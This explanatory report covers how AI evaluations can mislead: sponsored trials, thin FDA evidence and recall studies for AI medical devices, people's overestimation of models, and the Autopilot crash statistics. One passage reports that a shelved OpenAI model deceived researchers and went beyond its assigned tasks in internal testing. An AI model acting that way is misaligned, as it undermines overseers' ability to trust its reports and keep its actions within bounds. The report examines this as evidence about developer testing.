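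Neither study measured whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that either version of the model might save lives. It found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it only compared patients before and after the change, and it used billing codes to identify them. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

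## How far can a regulator rely on the developer's own trials?

A developer can run a trial carefully, report every number correctly and still get a more favourable result than an independent evaluator would. Whoever designs a trial makes many choices that don't appear in the final figures. Regulators often depend on these trials. The FDA decides most device applications using information from the manufacturer, and a 2017 federal report on Tesla's Autopilot relied on data Tesla supplied.

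### How an accurate trial can still be favourable

A developer running its own trial chooses the comparator, the product or method that the system is compared with. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The developer reran the competing models under the same conditions as its own in only eight of the reports. In 22, the developer copied at least some of the competitors' scores from other reports, which may have used different conditions.

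A copied score may be correct, but the developer has usually had more chances to find conditions that suit its own model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of this in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. For most of these models, the reported score was higher than the median across a range of plausible prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but says it can be unintentional, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

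Developers also choose the outcome their trials measure. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) reports an average sensitivity of 91% across 15 studies of commercial software that detects fractures on X-rays. In most of these studies, experts decided which patients had fractures by looking at X-rays. Two studies used CT scans, which can reveal fractures that an X-ray doesn't show, and the software's sensitivity was 72% in one and 42% in the other. The 42% was for chest X-rays, on which people also miss many fractures, but the 72% was for hands and wrists, where the average sensitivity was 95%. The results for Epic's first sepsis model also depended heavily on how evaluators defined sepsis.

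The choice of trial sites and patients matters because a system may work better in a well-equipped hospital than elsewhere. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for only 34 of the AI devices on the US market. They say that most of these trials were confined to single academic centres or health systems with ample resources. Some trials excluded pregnant women or people who didn't speak English, although doctors may use the same devices on these patients.

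A developer can also choose when to stop a trial. Suppose a system makes no difference to doctors' accuracy. If the developer analyses the data once, at the end, it still has a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If it analyses the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this, but only if they know how many times the developer analysed the data.

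A developer may not publish every trial. Of the 34 devices with registered trials, only 12 had results in the public registry. Some of the other trials may still have been running, but a developer has less reason to publish disappointing results quickly.

### Sponsorship in drug and device studies

Medical researchers have measured the combined effect of such choices by comparing company-sponsored studies with other studies. The largest comparison, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), reviewed 75 papers on drug and device studies. Sponsored studies had results favouring the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often, and their conclusions were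 less likely to agree with their own results.

The standard checks for bias didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random allocation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists other parts of a study that a sponsor can influence, including the research question, the analysis, the selection of results to report and the "spin" in the conclusions. A regulator who checks only the standard list could pass a trial that favours its sponsor.

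The review's evidence is weaker for devices than for drugs. Companies may also mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the effect.

Trials that compare one drug directly with another make this explanation less convincing. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among the industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were 20 times as high if its maker had paid for the trial. The confidence interval is 4.4 to 93, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even so, a better drug should win no matter who funds the trial. Companies may have paid for the comparisons they expected to win, which is also a way of choosing a favourable comparator.

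More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Doctors probably cite successful trials more, so these rates are likely higher than in trials generally.

*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery trials, found positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The first rate is 1.26 times the second, almost exactly the ratio in the Cochrane review. The difference was not statistically significant, probably because the hand surgery review was too small to detect an effect of that size.

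A regulator can still learn a lot from a sponsored trial. Suppose half of all products work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Suppose also that sponsorship turns 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones, which is enough to produce Cochrane's ratio of 1.27.

| | Independent trial | Sponsored trial |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result if the product works | 80% | 85% |
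| Favourable result if it doesn't | 20% | 42% |
| Chance that the product works, after a favourable result | 80% | 67% |
| Chance that the product works, after an unfavourable result | 20% | 20% |

A favourable sponsored trial raises the chance that the product works from 50% to 67%, while a favourable independent trial would raise it to 80%. An unfavourable sponsored trial is as informative as an unfavourable independent one, because in this example sponsorship never makes a good result look bad.

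### Is there a comparable measurement for AI?

Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for AI systems in general. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper about industry ties in language technology research, relies on studies of medicine and nutrition to explain why such ties are a concern.

The closest counterpart is a comparison within Husarek and colleagues' review of fracture software:

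| Funding | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4 | 94% | 86% |
| Other or none | 11 | 89% | 90% |

In the industry-funded studies, the software caught more fractures but also raised more false alarms. Software that flags fractures more readily would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that industry-funded studies made the software look better overall. The researchers also didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

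The two studies that used CT scans were both independent, which probably explains much of the gap in sensitivity. Leaving them out and giving the other nine independent studies equal weight raises the independent figure from 89% to roughly 92%. Developers might prefer to fund studies that use X-rays as the standard, which would make the gap a real effect of sponsorship, but two studies are too few to tell.

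Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 173 AI products sold in Europe. By 2023, 66% of the products had at least one peer-reviewed paper, compared with 36% in a 2020 review. But only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the company selling the product, compared with 49% of the earlier ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. European law requires clinical evidence for each product, but the evidence submitted for certification isn't public, so hospitals often have to rely on these papers.

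### What the US clearance files contain

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it clears. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public files for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. For 505 devices (56%), they found a report of a clinical performance study. For 218 (24%), they found a statement that the developer hadn't done one. The files for the other 180 (20%) contained neither.

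Even when a file reported a study, it often left out basic details. About half of the 505 files didn't give the study's design. Of the rest, 193 described retrospective studies (which use existing records), 41 prospective studies without random allocation, and 12 randomized trials. Only 183 files gave the device's sensitivity, and fewer than a third gave separate information for men and women. Without these details, a reader couldn't tell what share of ill patients the device would miss, or whether it had been tested on patients like their own.

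These are public summaries, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen more. Some devices may also need little clinical testing. If a developer changes only the menus of an approved product, a new study of its accuracy would add little.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence from registered trials of devices authorized up to December 2025. They found such trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices on the list (2.5%). In 28 of the trials, the main outcome was accuracy or some other indirect measure of benefit. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

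The count of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers found trials through links in FDA's summaries and would have missed any that weren't linked. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 devices with prospective or randomized studies in a shorter list of devices. But even if the true number of trials were several times higher, most devices would have reached the market without one.

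### Do untested devices have more recalls?

If weak evidence lets unreliable devices through, devices without clinical studies should have more recalls. Two research teams have checked this:

- Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found a clear association.
- Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker one that could be zero.

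| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group at higher risk | No reported validation | File doesn't say whether there was a clinical study |
| Estimate | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |
| Adjusted for hardware | No | Yes |
| Adjusted for problems reported after sale | No | Yes |

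An odds ratio compares the odds that a device is ever recalled, while a hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls happen. Recalls are rare enough here that both are close to a simple ratio of risks, and 1 means no difference. Ren and colleagues' interval includes 1. They still describe the risk as increased because they had decided to use that term whenever their model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a much looser standard than the usual one.

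The raw data in the two studies are more alike than the estimates are. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose files didn't say. Combining the last two groups and comparing them with the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the analysis.

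One likely reason is hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with a physical machine, but 2.1% of the software-only ones. A scanner can have a faulty part that has nothing to do with its AI. If developers of physical machines are also less likely to report a clinical study, some of the extra recalls that Lee and colleagues found among untested devices were due to hardware. The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware.

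Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much. Their model included problems that users and manufacturers had reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to problems and the problems lead to recalls, holding the problems constant hides part of the effect of poor testing. Comparing only smokers and non-smokers who were equally likely to have lung cancer would similarly hide part of smoking's effect on lifespan. Ren and colleagues also had more than 30 possible factors and only 43 recalled devices, so they used a statistical method designed to pull weak effects towards zero. The true association may well lie between the two estimates.

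Neither study shows that a lack of testing causes recalls, because developers decide which devices to test, and the tested devices may differ from the untested ones in other ways. For example, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Or more hospitals may use these companies' products, so someone is more likely to notice a fault.

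Recalls are also a poor measure of how often an AI system is wrong. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and the rest involved problems such as delays and physical hazards. A device that misses a few more tumours than its developer claimed may never be recalled. Both teams worked from FDA's list of AI devices, so their results are not independent confirmations.

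### Claims that outsiders tested

Direct tests by outsiders give clearer evidence about particular products. After lawyers cited court cases that chatbots had invented, companies began selling legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4.

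The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that didn't support it. A tool that linked only to real cases could therefore still fail their test, and a lawyer who read "hallucination-free" as a promise of correct answers would have overestimated it. However, the researchers included some deliberately difficult questions, such as ones based on a false premise, so the tools may do better in ordinary legal work.

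In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate on text from all kinds of AI programs. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had been tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

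The FTC attributes the 53% to independent testing. Workado settled the case, so no court ruled on the agency's allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence.

Outsiders could test these products because anyone could type in a question or paste in some text. To test a hospital's AI system, an outsider usually needs patient records and the hospital's cooperation, and may also need the developer's permission. Overstated claims about such systems can therefore last longer.

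### The case for trusting developers

Developers often have better access to a model than anyone else. They can test it months before release, search its training data and run it thousands of times at little cost. OpenAI, for example, noticed leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified partly by reading its own model's written reasoning. Developers also employ the people who know where a system is likely to fail.

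Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, so a regulator that ignored sponsored trials would have almost no evidence from trials. Cochrane's finding on blinding also suggests that companies can run some parts of a trial better than other researchers do.

Developers' tests also sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected it to be much better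 than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, where such failures do the most harm.

A regulator can most easily believe this kind of result, since OpenAI had little to gain from making its own model look worse. It is weaker evidence about the models that OpenAI does release, because outsiders don't know how close those came to failing the same tests. The decision not to release the model may also have been easier than it looks, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a new flagship model to sell. A start-up with one product and a few months of money left would find it much harder to act on a bad test result.

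## Why do people credit AI with more ability than its tests show?

Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human, affects how people interpret test results. A person who passes a hard exam can usually do easier related tasks, and many people expect the same of a language model. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives an example from the early days of ChatGPT, which passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". The exam score in such a case may be accurate, but people misjudge the model when they use the score to predict what else it can do.

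### Exams designed for people

Examiners use a test to estimate an ability that they can't observe directly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, describe the usual statistical model:

score on question *i* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* × ability + noise

Here α is the question's baseline score, and λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability. Test designers estimate both from the answers of a large sample of people. Suppose people have to work out an answer that a model can reproduce from memory. Then λ is high for people and close to zero for the model, and equal scores don't imply equal ability. A test has "measurement invariance" if people and models with the same ability would get the same pattern of scores. Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to check for this before comparing people with models.

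A model can seem to have an ordinary human personality just by giving the same answer to every question on a personality test. On one test with answers from 1 to 5, some questions are reverse-scored, so a 4 counts as a 2. If half the questions are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything gets an average of 3, which is close to human averages.

Some evidence suggests that abilities which go together in people don't always go together in models. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some of the correlations people expect between abilities were missing. Other abilities grouped together as they do in people, at least in small models. The study included too few large models to show much about the best ones.

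### GPT-4's bar exam result

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of that percentile in OpenAI's report. It roughly matched a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois exam, which attracts many people who failed in July. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 people who sat it in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

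| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez also gives the 48th as 45th in one place.) GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 in every row, and only the comparison group changed. The last two rows are estimates that assume a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. They reject the conclusion that the 90th percentile was an overstatement, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

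The GPT-4 episode combined two errors that could easily happen again, even though the model is now several generations old. People compared GPT-4 with a group that made it look good, and they treated its high rank on the exam as evidence of a lawyer's skill. Martínez points out that the exam is a weak measure of that skill even for people, because it covers general principles and not the law of any particular state. People also take it without books, while a model trained on a huge amount of text is in effect taking it with the books open. Anyone who gave GPT-4 legal writing to do because of the "top 10%" figure would have been especially misled, since its essays were much weaker than its multiple-choice answers.

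### Generalizing from a single answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people conclude from seeing a model answer one question. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would get a question right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

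For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When their estimate did change, the questions usually seemed related, and a small language model could predict the changes fairly well (an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing). So people generalize roughly as they would about a person, rather than assuming that a model which does one thing well does everything well. This sometimes misleads them. For example, people who saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic problem right, but Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, got the first right and the second wrong.

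A more capable model can therefore make more mistakes in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it makes no mistakes. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the same user gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, and it gets a third of them wrong.

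The researchers also reported that GPT-4 scored worst of eight models when mistakes had very serious consequences. Their score rewards high estimates on questions a model gets right and low estimates on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. It had the worst score, 0.379, for a user who insists on 99%, though the best score at that threshold was only 0.392.

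At the 99% setting, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score mostly depends on how much people would doubt the wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 63% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, about 61%. The small language model estimated these beliefs from 500 pairs of questions. The two-point gap is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, so it seems safer to conclude that people would be about as confident in a strong model's mistakes as in a weak model's.

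Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect AI to find the same tasks hard as humans do. They used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for people, and its success did not clearly depend on how hard a problem was for people. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants rated ChatGPT's chances of solving it about 3 points lower and a human's chances 6.5 points lower.

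In a second experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give AI only the hard problems.

Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34% of them ended up giving it both the hard and the easy problems. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box" with no human touches, only 15% did. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the experiment comes close to testing the exam inference directly. People seem to have concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must also be better at easy ones, even after 60 rounds of feedback.

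Human-like descriptions don't always have this effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read several pages about AI, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The analysis covered 815 people, including a group that read warnings about AI's dangers. The warnings shifted people's views, but the human-like phrases made little or no difference. The researchers asked for opinions on topics such as jobs and safety testing, but not how accurate a system would be. Their participants also only read about AI, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had to decide when to use it.

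### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users also have trouble judging a model's individual answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better results would have overestimated the models on this set even if their expectations were reasonable for everyday questions.

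The choice of questions matters less for the study's other main result. Participants rated a right answer higher than a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to trust, but the models' explanations conveyed little of it.

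In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' judgments were clearly better.

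All of these models are now out of date, but newer studies have found related errors:

- *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people rely too much on models that sound too sure of themselves, and not only in English.
- *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their predictions were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose.
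- In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones.

None of the three repeats the earlier experiments on the latest models, so it's unclear how large those particular errors are today.

### What drivers expect from "Autopilot"

A system's name can raise people's expectations before they use it. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver heard the names of two of five driver-assistance systems then on sale, with no brand or description, and judged what would be safe to do while using each system.

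According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), 33% or fewer did. About 800 drivers were asked about each name, which gives the 48% a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the gap is too large to be chance. All five systems required the driver to pay attention, and Tesla's manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature".

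Few of the drivers had used such a system, so the survey mostly measured first impressions, but these can last. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system*, 90 drivers received a short training on a real system under an invented name. They differed in how well they understood the system and how confident they were in it. Many of these differences persisted after they had driven the car, and some grew. Federal investigators later found a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

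### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike anthropomorphism, it describes how people use the output rather than what they believe about the machine. A nurse who trusts a faulty heart monitor over a patient's obvious symptoms shows automation bias without thinking of the monitor as a person. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers had documented automation bias in aviation and other fields long before language models existed.

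Following a machine can be the better choice, though. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model.

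Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. It is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this requirement will be easy to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision was. They also point out that the duty falls on the developer, although the bias arises in the organization that uses the system. Article 14 covers oversight of systems in use, so it doesn't address officials who are too trusting when they judge test results before a system is deployed.

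### What is known about professionals

Nearly all of this evidence is about users. The experiments recruited members of the public, and the road-safety studies recruited drivers. None of them tested professional evaluators or regulators.

Experts may make similar mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities, but those consultants were also users rather than AI experts. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that pressure on AI experts to show that they understand their systems encourages anthropomorphism, but it predicts this effect from psychological theory and does not measure it.

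*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines the use of language models in place of human participants in research. It warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model's predictions with human ones on new scenarios.

Professionals have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because they can test a model on thousands of questions and needn't generalize from one. But they also choose the tests, and they have often chosen exams designed for humans. Sühr and colleagues note that the technical reports for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 all included results on such exams. So far, the evidence that anthropomorphism makes evaluators overestimate AI consists mainly of examples like the bar exam.

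### The opposite mistake

People can also underestimate AI by insisting that it can't have human-like abilities, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily say a model's success doesn't prove it has an ability, but rarely add that a failure doesn't prove it lacks one.

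Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing an ability because the model's method isn't a human one. A model can add if it has learned a general procedure for addition, even one that no person uses, but not if it has only memorized a list of sums.

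*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a related double standard, in which people expect near-perfect results from machines and fault them for mistakes they excuse in humans.

Anthropomorphism can also lead people to underestimate AI's ability. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. After seeing a humanlike mistake, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after a stranger one. A person who made the stranger mistake would seem incompetent, but it was a poor guide to the quality of this chatbot's other answers.

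Millière and Rathkopf's argument is mainly about capability, so an evaluator could accept all of it and still rate a model's reliability as low. If a model fails because of how a question is worded, and customers word their questions that way, they will get wrong answers even if the model could have answered correctly with better instructions. But if only the test uses that wording, the test underestimates the model's reliability as well as its capability.

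## How did driver-assistance systems come to be recalled after years on the road?

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated an early version and closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers watching the road.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver has to correct its mistakes. A hazard usually leads to a crash only if the system and the driver both fail to handle it. Evaluators therefore have to judge both how well the system drives and how well people supervise it.

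### The inquiry that closed in 2017

On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car's emergency braking system gave no warning and didn't brake. The driver didn't react either, although the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

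NHTSA tested the emergency braking of a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. Both cars avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked said they had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's braking matched the rest of the industry's, and it found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed.

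A system can perform as designed and still be unreliable in the conditions people use it in. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. But drivers could switch it on anywhere, and NHTSA found that some had crashed in city traffic, construction zones and heavy rain. An evaluator who judges the system only under the conditions in the manual would not count these crashes as failures.

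NHTSA did consider misuse, which can amount to a defect under US law if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it. It ordered Tesla to explain what misuse its engineers had considered. They had foreseen that drivers might stop paying attention or even fall asleep, and had tested safeguards. The car checked for hands on the steering wheel and displayed a warning if it detected none for a while. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a more pronounced one after another 10. If the driver still didn't respond within five seconds, the car gradually slowed down. By the time it began to slow, a car going 70 miles per hour would have travelled more than half a mile since the first warning.

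In September 2016, Tesla added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver didn't respond adequately to warnings. NHTSA decided that Tesla's safeguards appeared to have addressed any unreasonable risk from misuse. It also thought distractions as long as the one in Florida were uncommon, and most of the crashes it reviewed had left less than three seconds to react. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

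The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, judged the same crash differently. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in 2017 that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside the environment it was designed for (Insurance Journal, 2018).

### The claim that crashes fell by 40%

NHTSA's 2017 report stated that the rate of crashes in which an airbag went off "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". According to a footnote, the rates covered all the miles the cars had driven, whether or not Autopilot was on. Musk quoted the figure the day the report came out, and one headline called Autopilot "vindicated". Tesla cited the figure again in March 2018, after another driver died in a crash with Autopilot on.

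NHTSA responded that May by calling its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", according to Insurance Journal. The agency had made the comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, a result that might have justified further investigation.

Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017. The agency refused, saying that publication could harm Tesla's competitive position. It released the data only after Quality Control Systems sued and a judge ruled against the agency. The company published its re-analysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

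The main problem was missing mileage data. To compare crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed, NHTSA needed each car's mileage at installation. Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after, and for most cars the two readings differed or at least one was missing.

| Mileage readings | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
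|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

NHTSA divided total crashes by total miles in the last row and got 1.33 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.81 after, a drop of 39%. But 18 of the 86 pre-installation crashes involved cars for which NHTSA had counted no pre-installation miles. Leaving those crashes out lowers the earlier rate to 1.05 and the drop to 22%.

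NHTSA left about 58 million more miles out of both totals because they fell in the gaps between readings. The crash rate fell by 38% if drivers covered all of those miles after installation, but rose by 47% if they covered them all before. If they drove half before and half after, the two rates are almost identical, at about 0.72. Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that, if the analysis was correct, Autosteer "makes little or no difference" (quoted in Morgan, 2019, *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*).

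Quality Control Systems focused on the 5,714 cars with complete mileage, whose crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that this ignored most of the 43,781 cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. The objection has some merit, because the 5,714 cars probably weren't typical. After installation, they crashed about 1.8 times as often per mile as the others in the table. The estimate is also imprecise. It rests on only 96 crashes, so its margin of error runs from a rise of about 4% to a rise of about 140%. Quality Control Systems said it couldn't judge how trustworthy the data were.

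The data therefore don't establish whether Autosteer made crashes more or less common. They also appear to end in July 2016, two months before Tesla introduced the strikeout safeguard, so they couldn't have shown whether it worked.

NHTSA said in 2019 that it was reviewing the re-analysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Insurance Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had made a "back of the envelope calculation" that had probably become more important than anyone intended.

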